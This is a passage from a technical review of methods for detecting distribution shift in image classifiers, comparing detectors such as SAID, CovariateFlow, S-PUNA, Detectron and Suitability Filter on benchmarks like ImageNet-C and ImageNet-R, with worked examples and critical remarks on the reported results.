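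4. For a test image, find the class ĉ that the classifier predicts. At each layer, compute the cosine similarity between the image's code z_l and the average code of the predicted class: s_l = (z_l · μ_ĉ,l) / (‖z_l‖ ‖μ_ĉ,l‖).
5. Average s_l over the layers and flag the image if the result is below a threshold.

For example, suppose the average dog code at one layer is (3, 4, 0, 0). An image with the code (4, 3, 0, 0) has a cosine similarity of 24/25, or 0.96. An image with the code (4, 0, 3, 0) scores only 12/25, or 0.48, because one of its active entries is normally inactive for dogs. If a blurred dog scores 0.48 at a middle layer and 0.96 at the last one, its average of 0.72 reflects a shift that the last layer's score alone would not show.

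Karmacharya and colleagues compared SAID with seven other detectors on ImageNet-C, ImageNet-ES and ImageNet-R. SAID had the best average AUROC with both the ViT and ResNet-50, though its lead was smaller with ResNet-50. On all three datasets, it did better with the intermediate layers than with the last layer alone.

The most useful layer depended on the shift. SAID separated ImageNet-C from clean photographs best at earlier layers, and ImageNet-R best at the last layer. This makes sense because corruption changes fine detail, whereas turning a dog into an origami figure also changes its shape and material. Giving more weight to particular layers helped with some shifts, but choosing the weights requires knowing what kind of shift to expect. Equal weights are a reasonable default when the kind of shift is unknown.

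SAID's autoencoders explain only part of its results. KNN gained even more than SAID from the intermediate layers, although SAID still had better final scores. Relative Mahalanobis sometimes got worse with more layers. SAID also needs less storage than KNN, because it keeps one average code per class and layer instead of a large collection of training vectors.

SAID's score also depends on whether the classifier is right, because it compares each image with the classifier's predicted class. If the classifier labels a sketch of a dog "cat", SAID compares the sketch with the average cat. That will usually lower the score, even if the drawing style hardly affects the code. The AUROCs don't show how much of SAID's success on shifted images comes from mislabelled ones. Testing SAID only on shifted images that the classifier labels correctly would show whether it detects the shift that the answer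 hides.

Karmacharya and colleagues also used GPT-5.5, a language model that can interpret images, to name the code entries and judge whether the names of the active entries described each test image. The names fitted clean images more often than shifted ones, and the gap was largest in the later layers. That could help an engineer understand an alarm. However, GPT-5.5 may also have difficulty interpreting a badly corrupted photograph, so some of the mismatches could be errors in its judgments.

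Training an autoencoder for each layer requires extra computation that Karmacharya and colleagues describe as substantial, but it need not be prohibitive. *Sparsity as a Key* (2026), which uses sparse autoencoders to detect new classes, reports training one on ImageNet in about 17 minutes on a single consumer graphics card.

### No detector is best on every shift

BROAD was an early attempt to compare many detectors on other shifts as well as new classes. In 2023, Guille-Escuret and colleagues ran 17 existing detectors on it and found that each did poorly on at least one type of shift. On severe corruptions with a ResNet-50, energy got 91% and ViM 87%, about the same as MSP. With the ViT, the all-layer Mahalanobis detector got 96%, compared with 84% for energy.

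They then combined detectors by computing eight scores for each of 45,000 clean images, keeping only the images that the classifier labelled correctly, and fitting a mixture of ten Gaussian distributions to the scores. The combined detector flags images whose set of scores is unusual, even if each score is ordinary by itself. With the ViT, its average AUROC over the five types of shift was 84%, compared with 78% for the best single detector. On corruptions alone, it scored 93%, slightly below the all-layer Mahalanobis detector. The combination is more consistent, but the full version takes up to 14 times as long as classifying the image. A faster version adds only 19% to 25% to the classifier's running time and is nearly as good.

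Guille-Escuret and colleagues also found that detectors ranked similarly on shift detection and error detection, and suggested that there may be no need to sacrifice one goal for the other. This conclusion depends on their error test, which leaves out shifted images that the classifier gets right. The two goals conflict on those images, and feature-based detectors discarded most of them in tests by Yang, Zhang and Russakovsky.

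In a larger comparison in 2026, Mondal and colleagues tested 21 detectors with a ResNet-50 on ImageNet-C, ImageNet-R, ImageNet-V2 and five datasets from BROAD. They tuned any adjustable settings on images of new classes, so the results show how well detectors built to find new classes handle other shifts. The table gives AUROCs for eight of the detectors. BigGAN is a neural network that generates images of ImageNet classes. PLF is the paper's own method, which rescales each feature with a curve made of three straight pieces before computing the energy.

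| Detector | ImageNet-C | ImageNet-R | ImageNet-V2 | BigGAN images | Average of all eight datasets |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Temperature scaling | 86.3% | 83.8% | 58.4% | 61.6% | 71.7% |
| PLF | 84.7% | 86.3% | 58.1% | 54.0% | 71.2% |
| ViM | 84.9% | 87.9% | 57.3% | 38.3% | 69.8% |
| Energy | 82.5% | 87.0% | 58.6% | 42.4% | 69.0% |
| KNN | 85.0% | 87.6% | 56.4% | 37.9% | 68.1% |
| MSP | 78.5% | 80.5% | 58.5% | 41.4% | 68.0% |
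| GradNorm | 80.1% | 69.7% | 54.4% | 75.6% | 65.2% |
| Mahalanobis, last layer | 69.1% | 69.8% | 51.7% | 32.9% | 59.2% |

Temperature scaling had the best average of all 21 detectors. It divides every logit by a constant before applying softmax, then uses the highest probability as the score. Dividing the clean dog's logits by 2 lowers its highest probability from 0.84 to 0.63. Other images' probabilities fall by different amounts, so the ranking of the images can change. Temperature scaling uses only the logits, so a detector doesn't need the inner layers to get a good average on these datasets.

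The BigGAN images were the hardest dataset, with an average AUROC of 44% across the 21 detectors. Fifteen detectors did worse than chance, meaning they usually scored the generated images as more familiar than real photographs. BigGAN learned to generate each class from the same photographs used to train the classifier, so its dogs, for example, may be unusually typical. Someone checking for fake photographs would want the detector to flag these images, but someone who only wants to catch wrong labels might not.

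Temperature scaling's first place also depends on the BigGAN images. Without them, ViM comes first with an average of 74.3%, and temperature scaling drops to fifth with 73.2%. Temperature scaling's 61.6% on the BigGAN images is surprising, because MSP, which is the same method with a constant of 1, got 41.4%, and ODIN, which typically uses a very large constant, got 44.3%. It is unclear why a constant in between would score so much higher, so this result should be checked before anyone chooses temperature scaling because of it.

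No detector scored above 58.8% on ImageNet-V2, which is unsurprising because its photographs are so similar to the originals. Across ImageNet-C, ImageNet-R and ImageNet-V2, ViM averaged 76.7%, energy 76.1% and MSP 72.5%. ViM uses features as well as logits, but with this ResNet-50 it beat energy by less than one point, far less than the all-layer Mahalanobis detector gained with the ViT in BROAD.

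Using more layers can also make detection worse. A Mahalanobis detector that combines several layers got only 46.7% on ImageNet-C in tests by Mondal and colleagues, although the equal-weight version had reached 89.4% with a ResNet-50 on BROAD's corruptions. The difference in corruptions is unlikely to explain a gap of more than 40 points. The way the layers are combined may matter more. The standard method learns a weight for each layer from example OOD inputs, and weights that suit those examples may not suit blur or snow.

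### Easy to detect in red, hard to detect in black

Anthony and colleagues studied why a detector may catch one unexpected object and miss another of the same shape and size. They found detection was usually easier when the object resembled the part of the image that the classifier relies on. They call this the Invisible Gorilla Effect, after a psychology experiment in which many people counting passes between basketball players in white shirts failed to notice a person in a black gorilla suit walking through the scene.

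Anthony and colleagues' most convincing test used chest X-rays, in which the heart appears bright. They trained classifiers to recognise enlarged hearts, then added small squares covering 1% of the image. The Mahalanobis detector found bright squares more easily than dark ones, by an average of 6.3% in AUROC. They then darkened the hearts in the training images and trained new classifiers. This time the detector found dark squares more easily, by 4.3%. The squares and the detector were the same in both experiments, so the change in the training images must have caused the reversal.

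Anthony and colleagues also tested 40 detectors on photographs of skin lesions containing ink marks or the colour charts that doctors place beside a lesion. The lesions are reddish, so red ink resembles them and green, purple or black ink does not. Because red charts might differ from black ones in more than colour, they recoloured the charts digitally and kept their texture. Most detectors still did worse on the colours that didn't match the lesions. On images of small metal parts, KNN's AUROC was 71% for ink similar in colour to the parts and 37% for other ink, though that test had only 16 inked images.

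On the skin photographs, the AUROC of feature-based detectors was on average 7.1 points lower for colours unlike the lesions, compared with 1.5 points for confidence-based ones. But a small drop can simply mean that a detector was poor to begin with. On colour charts unlike the lesions, the best feature-based detector still reached 96%, against 77% for the best confidence-based one. On ink unlike the lesions, the best of each kind reached about 75%, so using features gave no advantage. These figures are for the best of many settings for each detector and would probably be lower in use.

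Anthony and colleagues suspected that colour changes mostly affect high-variance directions, which the Mahalanobis distance gives less weight. To check this, they found the main directions of variation in the training features. For each direction, they measured, as an AUROC between 50% and 100%, how well the features along it separated artefacts of similar colours from those of dissimilar colours. Directions with more variance tended to separate the colours better, with a rank correlation of 0.47.

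Their correction removes the five most colour-sensitive directions from the features:

f⊥ = (I − UUᵀ)f

The columns of U are the five directions, I is the identity matrix, and UUᵀf is the part of f that lies along those directions. The detector uses f⊥ instead of f. Anthony and colleagues chose the directions using colour charts and tested the correction on ink, where the gap between similar and dissimilar colours shrank for several feature-based detectors. The correction can therefore carry over from one kind of artefact to another.

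The success of this correction only partly confirms the explanation. If a direction already adds little to the Mahalanobis distance, removing it should change the distance only slightly. The five directions clearly contribute to the effect, but their high variance may not be the whole reason.

Varying the colours of the training images was less reliable. With strong variation, KNN's AUROC on dissimilar ink rose from about 70% to 78%, but the AUROC of DICE, a confidence-based detector, fell from 69% to 58% on red ink. The classifiers also became 5.5 percentage points less accurate on ordinary images.

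## Do models of the input, or examples of the shift, do better?

Nearly all the detectors described so far depend on a network trained to tell classes apart, and such a network can lose information about a shift. A detector can instead use a separate model of clean images and flag images that depart from it. This approach needs no class labels. Another option is to train a detector on images that contain the shift, if someone has already collected them.

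### The most likely image is not a typical one

A generative model of images assigns each image x a likelihood p(x), a probability density that is high where training images are common. A simple example shows why flagging images with a low likelihood isn't enough.

Suppose an image consists of 3,072 numbers, as a CIFAR-10 image does (32 × 32 pixels in three colours), and each number independently follows a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. Apart from a constant,

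log p(x) = −‖x‖²/2

where ‖x‖² is the sum of the squared numbers. The most likely image is therefore all zeros, a blank grey square. But the sum of 3,072 squares has mean 3,072 and standard deviation √(2 × 3,072), or 78, so practically every image from this distribution has a sum between 2,700 and 3,450. The density is highest at the blank image, but the region around it is so small that images almost never fall there. A test that flags only low likelihoods would accept the blank image.

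Milder changes cause the same problem. Multiplying every number by 0.9, which slightly reduces contrast, lowers the typical sum to about 2,488, more than seven standard deviations below the clean average. The faded images are all more likely than the clean ones, so the test's AUROC is close to 0%. Multiplying by 1.1 instead gives an AUROC close to 100%.

A typicality test flags images whose log-likelihood is far from the clean average, whether too high or too low. It catches both changes of contrast but misses some other abnormal images. For example, an image in which every number is exactly 1 has a sum of 3,072 and passes the test, although it is also a blank square.

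### Modelling the fine detail

*Can Your Generative Model Detect Out-of-Distribution Covariate Shift?* (Viviers, Valiuddin and colleagues, 2024) introduced CovariateFlow, which models only an image's fine detail. Blurring the image x slightly gives its coarse content, x_L, and subtracting x_L from x leaves the fine detail, x_H. The model learns p(x_H | x_L) because the normal amount of detail depends on the content. For example, camera noise varies with brightness, and fur has more fine detail than sky.

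CovariateFlow is a conditional normalizing flow, a chain of reversible steps that turns x_H into numbers z that follow simple bell curves. Each of its 16 main steps changes half the pixels, in a checkerboard pattern, by amounts computed from the other half and from x_L. Because the steps are reversible, the model can compute the likelihood exactly:

log p(x_H | x_L) = log p(z) + log |det(dz/dx_H)|

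The last term corrects for stretching. If z is a single number and x = 2z, the density curve for x is twice as wide as the curve for z, so it must be half as high. The density is 0.242 at z = 1 and 0.121 at the matching point, x = 2.

The detector uses two quantities, the log-likelihood L and the length G of its gradient, which measures how quickly L changes as the pixels change. Viviers and colleagues use G as their typicality score. They combine the two in the normalized score distance (NSD):

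NSD = |L − μ_L|/σ_L + |G − μ_G|/σ_G

Here μ and σ are the averages and standard deviations on clean images. An image whose L is 3 standard deviations above average and whose G is 2 below has an NSD of 5. If both quantities follow bell curves, clean images have an average NSD of 1.6. The detector flags images with a high NSD.

Viviers and colleagues trained one model on clean CIFAR-10 images and another on ImageNet-200, a set of 64-by-64-pixel images from 200 ImageNet classes. They tested whether each model could tell clean test images from corrupted ones. The table gives AUROCs averaged over the five corruption severities.

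| Corruption | CIFAR-10, likelihood | CIFAR-10, NSD | ImageNet-200, likelihood | ImageNet-200, NSD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian noise | 100% | 100% | 78% | 75% |
| Defocus blur | 21% | 68% | 5% | 81% |
| Fog | 19% | 69% | 2% | 85% |
| Contrast | 10% | 80% | 0% | 91% |
| Brightness | 68% | 58% | 39% | 55% |
| JPEG compression | 48% | 47% | 12% | 69% |
| All corruptions | 58% | 75% | 26% | 72% |

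Likelihood alone ranks blurred, foggy and low-contrast images as more familiar than clean ones, as the bell-curve example predicts. NSD corrects this and detects noise almost as well as likelihood alone does. Its average AUROC rises with severity from 66% to 82% on CIFAR-10, and from 64% to 80% on ImageNet-200.

Brightness changes are hard to detect, probably because they mostly affect the coarse content, which the model conditions on. Viviers and colleagues define covariate shift as a change in the fine detail that leaves the distribution of coarse content roughly the same. This definition fits noise and blur better than brightness changes, and it excludes sketches, which change both the fine detail and the coarse content.

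On ImageNet-200 at the mildest severity, likelihood alone ranked corrupted images as more familiar than clean ones for all 15 corruptions, including Gaussian noise, with an AUROC of 29%. This is odd because noise should make an image less likely, as it did on CIFAR-10, where the AUROC was 100%. Perhaps the corrupted files had also been resized or compressed differently from the clean ones, which would have smoothed them. If so, part of the 72% average reflects file processing instead of the intended corruptions.

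The method relies heavily on the coarse content, x_L. Its average AUROC on CIFAR-10 fell from 74.9% to 62.6% when only one early step of the flow used x_L, instead of every main step. CovariateFlow also beat GLOW, an older flow that models the whole image, by 5.6 points on CIFAR-10 and 7.8 on ImageNet-200 when both used NSD. But Viviers and colleagues compared it only with other generative models, so their results don't show whether it beats classifier-based detectors.

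Gabetni and colleagues compared the two approaches, using three detectors built on diffusion models, which generate images by removing noise step by step. On ImageNet-V2, the diffusion-based detectors had AUROCs of 62% to 63%, compared with 59% for the best detector based on a ViT classifier. On ImageNet-R, the diffusion-based detectors had AUROCs of 63% to 72%, well below ViM's 87%. Modelling the input therefore had no general advantage in these tests, but they did not include CovariateFlow.

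### What kind of shift is it?

Someone who knows what kind of shift has occurred can respond more selectively, for example by cleaning up a noisy image but discarding a picture of a new class. Jaziri, Rogmann and colleagues (2026) argue in *Beyond Binary Out-of-Distribution Detection* that a single detector score can't support such decisions.

Researchers tested detectors for a CIFAR-10 classifier on five kinds of unusual image: photographs altered by an adversarial attack, mirror images, photographs with 20% of their pixels blacked out, butterflies and handwritten digits. Each kind's scores differed from those for clean images, but the scores for the five kinds overlapped heavily. The researchers then trained a small network to identify the kind of shift from a detector's score. It was right 38% of the time with MSP, 43% with energy and 50% with the Mahalanobis detector. Guessing among five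 equally common kinds would be right 20% of the time.

They also proved that, for almost any single score, there are two different shifted distributions that produce the same distribution of scores as clean data. The blank image of ones illustrates this, because its sum of squares is ordinary. The proof also works for a list of scores, provided that different images can share the same list. Using more scores therefore reduces the number of undetectable shifts but doesn't eliminate them.

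Their own method, DISC, produces such a list with a diffusion model trained on clean images:

1. Add noise to the test image at several strengths.
2. At each strength, have the diffusion model estimate the image without the noise.
3. Compare the noisy and denoised versions in several ways, including pixel error, similarity of local structure, similarity according to a pretrained network, and differences in texture.
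4. Put all the results in one list. With 10 noise strengths and 6 comparisons, for example, the list has 60 numbers.

DISC detects shifts using an isolation forest fitted to lists from clean images. This method repeatedly splits the data at random and treats an image as unusual if a few splits separate it from the rest. To identify the kind of shift, DISC uses a small network trained on labelled examples of each kind.

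With CIFAR-10 as the clean data, DISC identified the kind of shift 71.3% of the time. Jaziri and colleagues got 70.8% by giving the same network the scores of ten existing detectors, so most of the gain on CIFAR-10 comes from using several scores, not from diffusion. But with ImageNet as the clean data, DISC got 62.0%, compared with 33.7% for the combined scores.

For detection alone, DISC's AUROC was 82.6% on CIFAR-10, slightly below the Mahalanobis detector's 84.2%. On ImageNet it was 74.0%, against 65.3% for the best of the ten existing detectors. These averages include both covariate shifts and new classes, so they don't show how well DISC detects covariate shift specifically. Mirror images are also a doubtful test, since a mirrored photograph of a dog could easily pass for an ordinary training image.

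### Learning from a mixed pile of images

Suppose a hospital installs a second scanner and stores the scans from both machines together without recording which came from which. It also has some older scans that certainly came from the first machine. Positive-unlabelled (PU) learning can train a classifier from this kind of data, using the older scans as labelled positives and the mixed scans as the unlabelled set.

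Many PU methods estimate errors on the shifted images by subtraction. Let π be the share of clean images in the pile, p the share of known clean images that a detector flags, and u the share of the pile that it flags. Then

share of shifted images flagged = (u − πp) / (1 − π)

If the detector flags 5% of known clean images and 40% of a set that is half clean and half shifted, it flags 75% of the shifted images. The method can therefore measure and improve the detector without any labelled shifted images. But the assumed clean fraction must be roughly right, because changing it from 50% to 60% raises the estimate from 75% to 92.5%.

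Gabetni and colleagues argue that such estimates become unstable when clean and shifted images overlap heavily. Their method, S-PUNA, sorts the pile gradually instead:

1. Compute features for every image from the sixth block of a ViT, about halfway through the network.
2. Find the images in the pile that are closest to known clean images and those that are furthest away. Use 30 of each to start a clean set and a shifted set.
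3. For each remaining image, compare its average distance to its 100 nearest neighbours in each set. Add the 1,500 clearest cases to each set, and repeat.
4. Stop when the spectral entropy of the shifted set falls.
5. Train a small neural network to distinguish the two sets, and use it as the detector.

Spectral entropy measures how evenly the features vary across directions. It equals −Σ λᵢ ln λᵢ, where λᵢ is the share of the variation along the i-th main direction. Four equal shares give 1.39, while shares of 0.7, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.1 give 0.94. Clean images that enter the shifted set by mistake should add variation along the line between the two groups, making the shares less equal and lowering the entropy.

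The paper presents a proof that a little contamination always lowers the entropy, but this is not true in general. If one direction has 90% of the variation and another has 10%, contamination along the second makes the shares more equal and raises the entropy. The stopping rule is therefore a rule of thumb, and the evidence for it comes from the experiments.

For ImageNet, Gabetni and colleagues used 1,000 labelled clean images and a mixed set of 7,000 clean and 7,000 shifted images, then tested the detector on images outside the mixed set. The table gives AUROCs. GenImage contains pictures of ImageNet classes made by generative models. The third column gives the best result from 29 detectors that learned without shifted images, including methods that detect anomalies in features. The last column gives the result for a network trained with every image correctly labelled as clean or shifted.

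| Shifted images | MSP | Best without shifted images | S-PUNA | Fully labelled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet-V2 | 57.5% | 63.0% | 96.4% | 97.1% |
| GenImage | 59.2% | 62.4% | 99.4% | 99.6% |
| ImageNet-R | 67.0% | 87.1% | 97.3% | 97.9% |
| ImageNet-C | 74.7% | 85.6% | 99.7% | 99.9% |

S-PUNA did almost as well as the network with full labels. It averaged 98.2%, compared with 90.6% for the best rival PU method. With ResNet-50 features, the average fell to 91.6%.

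The ImageNet-V2 result is surprising because those photographs look so much like the originals. The total variation bound also applies to S-PUNA, so an AUROC of 96.4% is possible only if the distance between the two distributions is at least 0.73. The two sets of images must therefore differ in some consistent way that people don't notice, perhaps in how the files were resized or compressed. A detector that finds such a difference meets the goal of flagging every shifted input, but its alarms may be unrelated to whether the classifier's answers can be trusted.

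S-PUNA's performance also depends on its settings and on how much of the pile is shifted. Starting with 100 images in each set instead of 30 lowered its AUROC from 97% to 72% on ImageNet-R and from 96% to 50% on ImageNet-V2. A user with no labelled shifted images would have trouble noticing this failure. The average over the four datasets also fell, to 91.6%, when only 5% of the pile was shifted.

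### From one shift to another

A detector trained on one shift may encounter another. The next table shows how well S-PUNA did on shifts absent from its pile.

| Shift in the pile | Tested on ImageNet-V2 | Tested on GenImage | Tested on ImageNet-R | Tested on ImageNet-C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet-V2 | – | 91.0% | 81.0% | 70.0% |
| GenImage | 89.7% | – | 81.7% | 72.6% |
| ImageNet-R | 79.2% | 87.3% | – | 68.2% |
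| ImageNet-C | 62.8% | 56.8% | 71.2% | – |

The transfer results are mixed, although Gabetni and colleagues describe the transfer as robust. Training on ImageNet-V2, GenImage or ImageNet-R helped a lot with the two subtle shifts, ImageNet-V2 and GenImage, which detectors trained without shifted images can barely detect. On ImageNet-C, however, every transferred detector did worse than MSP, and on ImageNet-R every one did worse than ViM. Training on corruptions transferred worst. An engineer who can't predict the next shift would do better to keep an ordinary detector alongside one trained on shifted images.

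### Costs and robust classifiers

| Method | Data needed | Computing | Main assumption |
|---|---|---|---|
| CovariateFlow | Clean images, no class labels | A small flow with under a million parameters; 60 ms to score an image, or 23 ms without the gradient | The shift changes fine detail in a way the coarse content doesn't explain |
| DISC | Clean images, plus labelled examples of each shift to name it | Denoising at many noise strengths, then several comparisons at each | The chosen comparisons respond to the shift |
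| S-PUNA | Some known clean images and a mixed pile containing the shift | Repeated neighbour searches in training, then half a ViT and a small network per image | Future shifts resemble those in the pile |

CovariateFlow and DISC don't use the deployed classifier, so replacing it with a more robust one leaves their scores unchanged. Viviers and colleagues see this independence as an advantage for finding faults in imaging equipment, where there may be no suitable classifier. But it also means the scores don't depend on whether the classifier's answer is right. If a new classifier handles blur better, CovariateFlow will still flag the same blurred photographs, even though the classifier now gets more of them right.

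S-PUNA can lose sensitivity if its features come from a network that has learned to ignore the shift, but the loss may be small. When Gabetni and colleagues used features from block 11 of the ViT, close to the output, the average AUROC fell only from 98.2% to 97.0%. Those late features still contained plenty of information about the shift, even though the MSP of the same kind of network barely changed on ImageNet-V2.

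They also used S-PUNA with DINOv2 to separate normal driving scenes from scenes in adverse conditions, with an AUROC of 82.8%. DINOv2's features support accurate classification under many shifts, so the result shows that robust features can still reveal a shift. They didn't repeat the test with a less robust network, so it doesn't show how much robustness reduces sensitivity to shifts.

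## Is a shift easier to find in a batch than in a single input?

Most of the detectors so far score each input separately, so a small change in scores is hard to distinguish from ordinary variation between inputs. Suppose a new scanner lowers every detector score by 0.2 standard deviations. A random clean input then scores higher than a random shifted one with probability Φ(0.2/√2), so the AUROC is only 0.56.

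An average of many scores varies much less than a single score. If the scores are independent, the standard deviation of an average of n scores, called the standard error, is 1/√n times that of a single score. For 100 scores it is 0.1, so the same scanner moves the average by two standard errors. The AUROC for telling a shifted batch of 100 from a clean one is Φ(2/√2), or 0.92. A threshold that raises a false alarm on 5% of clean batches catches 64% of shifted batches of 100 and 99% of shifted batches of 400.

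Batches also help when the two distributions overlap. In the earlier example, where the share of blurred photographs rose from 20% to 30%, the best possible AUROC on single photographs was 0.55. Counting the blurred photographs in batches of 100 gives an AUROC of 0.95, because a batch from the training distribution contains about 20, with a standard deviation of 4, and a deployment batch contains about 30, with a standard deviation of about 5.

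However, an alarm on a batch shows only that the stream of inputs has changed, not which inputs are shifted. If ten images in a batch of 100 score two standard deviations lower and the other 90 are clean, the average falls by 0.2 standard deviations, just as it would if all 100 images scored 0.2 lower. Flagging the whole batch in the first case would reject 90 clean images. A larger batch doesn't help if the shift leaves the distribution of scores unchanged, as when brightness changes but the classifier ignores it. The inputs also need to be reasonably independent, because a hundred consecutive frames from one video carry much less information than a hundred separate photographs.

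### Two-sample tests and their false alarms

A two-sample test measures how often chance alone would produce a difference at least as large as the one between two batches. The Kolmogorov–Smirnov (KS) test measures that difference as the largest gap between the batches' cumulative distributions. In the ten-image example, one of the five clean images has an MSP of 0.75 or less, compared with three of the five shifted ones, a gap of 0.4. No other cut-off gives a larger gap. Of all the ways to split the ten scores into two groups of five, 87% give a gap of at least 0.4, so these ten images give no evidence of a shift. If each batch had 100 images and the gap were the same, fewer than one split in a million would give a gap that large.

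The user chooses the false alarm rate in advance, usually 5%, and the test raises an alarm only if the gap is larger than 95% of the gaps that chance produces. This rate applies to each test, so a hospital that runs a 5% test every day will get about 18 false alarms a year from a scanner that never changes. Testing several quantities at once also raises the chance of a false alarm. Ten independent tests at 5% give at least one false alarm 40% of the time. The Bonferroni correction divides the 5% among the tests, so each of the ten runs at 0.5%.

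In *Failing Loudly*, Rabanser, Günnemann and Lipton (2018) made an early comparison of such tests on images. They altered handwritten digits and CIFAR-10 photographs with noise, rotations, zooms and adversarial changes, and in some tests also changed the mix of classes. Because two-sample tests work poorly on thousands of pixels, they first tried several ways of reducing each image to a shorter list of numbers. The best method overall was to run a KS test on each class's softmax probability from an ordinary classifier and apply the Bonferroni correction. The table shows how often this method detected shifts of different sizes at a 5% significance level.

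| Size of shift | 10 images | 50 images | 1,000 images | 10,000 images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 0% | 14% | 40% | 54% |
| Medium | 14% | 39% | 66% | 76% |
| Large | 32% | 78% | 96% | 100% |

Even with 10,000 images, the method detected the mildest noise only 10% of the time. Detection also depended on the share of images in the batch that were altered. With 50 images, the detection rate was 61% when all of them were altered and 24% when only a tenth were. These rates come from only five random splits of the data per condition, so small differences mean little.

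Almansour and Tonguz (2026), in *Distribution Shift Detection in Remote Sensing Imagery using Machine Learning Models*, tried single-input and batch detection on the same shift. They trained a ResNet-18 on one collection of aerial photographs and ran it on another with the same classes, where its accuracy fell from 98% to 84%. Detectors that judged one photograph at a time had AUROCs between 71% and 77%. Tests on windows of 16, 32 or 64 photographs generally detected the shift more often as the windows grew, though one test had a low detection rate with small windows and another did well even with 16. A drone has to collect a full window before it can run the test, a delay that could matter if it needs to react within milliseconds.

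### Shifts that do no harm

Two-sample tests detect harmless shifts too. Rabanser and colleagues found a shift between the official training and test images of MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits, although researchers usually treat the two sets as a random split. Many of the most unusual images were sixes, which lean slightly further to the right in the training set. In another experiment, the known images showed objects from one range of angles and the new images showed the same objects from the opposite range. The test detected the change easily, but the classifier was just as accurate on the new images.

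The choice between flagging every shift and flagging only untrustworthy predictions therefore also applies to batches, where it becomes a choice between detecting any shift and detecting only harmful shift. In *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift*, Leest, Gerostathopoulos and colleagues (2026) note that people often track changes in the data because labels are missing or late, but that detecting a shift doesn't show how it affects the model.

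Harm from a shift is easier to define for a batch than for a single input. When a model guesses on ink-covered skin lesions, each lucky guess counts as a correct answer, but the harm is clear when accuracy over a batch falls to 50%. An average can still hide harm, for example if accuracy falls for one group of patients and rises for another.

Rabanser and colleagues suggest using a few labels to measure how much a shift harms a classifier's accuracy. They train a second classifier to tell known images from new ones, have someone label the images it most confidently classifies as new, and check the original classifier's predictions on those. This needs far fewer labels than checking the whole batch, but it tests the most unusual images, so it could overestimate the average loss of accuracy.

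### Detectron: looking for classifiers that disagree

Ginsberg, Liang and Krishnan (2022), in *A Learning Based Hypothesis Test for Harmful Covariate Shift*, developed a test called Detectron that needs no labels for the new data. Any classifier that does well on ordinary photographs has to call the clean dog a dog. But the training photographs may leave open what to call a sketch, so two equally good classifiers can give different answers. Detectron deliberately trains classifiers to disagree with the deployed one on new inputs, and measures how easily they can do so without getting worse on known data. It works as follows:

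1. Continue training a copy of the deployed classifier on the labelled training data and the new batch together. On the training data, the loss rewards correct labels. On the new batch, it rewards any label except the deployed classifier's.
2. Give each new input a weight of 1/(n + 1), where n is the size of the batch. With ten new inputs, disagreeing on all of them is worth 10/11, slightly less than getting one more training example right. Stop if accuracy on held-out known data falls by more than 5%.
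3. Set aside the new inputs on which the copy disagrees and train another copy on the rest, up to five copies in total. Let φ be the share of the batch on which at least one copy disagrees with the deployed classifier.
4. Repeat the procedure on 100 batches of known inputs that the classifier didn't train on. Raise an alarm if φ for the new batch is higher than in 95% of these.

The loss on a new input is the average of −ln p over all the classes except the deployed classifier's answer. If that answer is "dog", the loss is −½(ln p_cat + ln p_horse), which is lowest when cat and horse each get a probability of one half.

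Step 4 is necessary because the copies learn to disagree on some known inputs too. Suppose they usually disagree on two or three of ten known inputs, and disagree on more than five in only one batch out of 20. If they disagree on eight of ten new inputs, Detectron raises an alarm.

A second version averages the class probabilities from the deployed classifier and its copies for each input, then measures how evenly the averaged probabilities are spread over the classes. A KS test compares these values for new and known inputs. The table shows its detection rates at a 5% false alarm rate, along with those of the best of seven rival methods in each case. CIFAR-10.1 is a newly collected test set for CIFAR-10, Camelyon17 contains slides of lymph nodes from different hospitals, and the heart disease records come from different health systems.

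| Shift | Best rival, 10 examples | Detectron, 10 examples | Best rival, 50 examples | Detectron, 50 examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10.1 | 33% | 35% | 74% | 92% |
| Camelyon17 | 42% | 97% | 89% | 100% |
| Heart disease | 15% | 45% | 98% | 100% |

Ten slides were almost always enough to detect the change of hospital. CIFAR-10.1 is a much subtler shift, and Detectron had no clear advantage there with ten images, because each detection rate comes from 100 random batches and is uncertain by about five percentage points.

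All three shifts lowered the classifier's accuracy, and the 5% false alarm rate applies to batches with no shift. The results therefore show that Detectron is sensitive to harmful shifts, but not that it ignores harmless ones. Detectron also measures only the possibility of harm, since the deployed classifier could be right on every sketch even if other classifiers, equally good on photographs, would get them wrong.

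Detectron also takes a lot of computation. Calibration can require 500 short training runs, and each new batch can require up to five more, so the training data must remain available. D3M, introduced in *Reliably Detecting Model Failures in Deployment Without Labels* (Nguyen, Shui and colleagues, 2025), avoids this by training the classifier's last layer to produce a range of plausible logits for each input. It draws many sets of predictions for a batch, finds the set that disagrees most with the classifier's usual answers, and compares that set's disagreement rate with those from known batches.

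Nguyen and colleagues also tested a shift that did little harm. A model trained on hospital records from before 2018 predicted which patients would die within 14 days. Its performance hardly changed on later records, and D3M rarely raised an alarm. When they trained a model on patients aged 18 to 52 and applied it to other age groups, performance fell and D3M detected the shift. With ten examples from Camelyon17, D3M's detection rate was 89%, with a false alarm rate of up to 10%. The Detectron figures they report match those that Ginsberg and colleagues obtained at a 5% false alarm rate, so the comparison favours D3M.

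### Proving that accuracy has not fallen

An ordinary test assumes that nothing has changed, so a small batch may raise no alarm simply because it contains too little evidence. *Suitability Filter* (Pouget, Yaghini and colleagues, 2025) instead assumes that accuracy has fallen by more than an acceptable margin, m, and approves the classifier only if the new data provide strong evidence against that assumption. Otherwise it returns "inconclusive". A 5% significance level therefore limits how often the test approves a classifier whose accuracy has fallen by more than m, rather than how often it raises a false alarm.

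The new data have no labels, so the filter has to estimate accuracy. For each answer, it uses a formula fitted to labelled known data to combine 12 measures of the classifier's output, including MSP and energy, into a probability that the answer is correct. It averages these probabilities over a batch to estimate accuracy, then compares the result with the same average for the known test data.

Pouget and colleagues ran nearly 29,000 tests with a classifier of land use in satellite images, setting m to zero. The filter never approved the classifier in the roughly 8,400 tests where accuracy was more than three percentage points lower on the new images than on the test images. It sometimes wrongly approved the classifier when the drop was smaller. When accuracy was more than three points higher on the new images, it approved the classifier over 80% of the time, and it always did so when the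 gain was more than six points.

The number of tests makes this evidence look stronger than it is. The tests combine each of 46 groups of new images with 210 ways of dividing the known data and three trained classifiers. They are therefore far from independent, and 46 is a better estimate of how many different shifts the filter was tested on.

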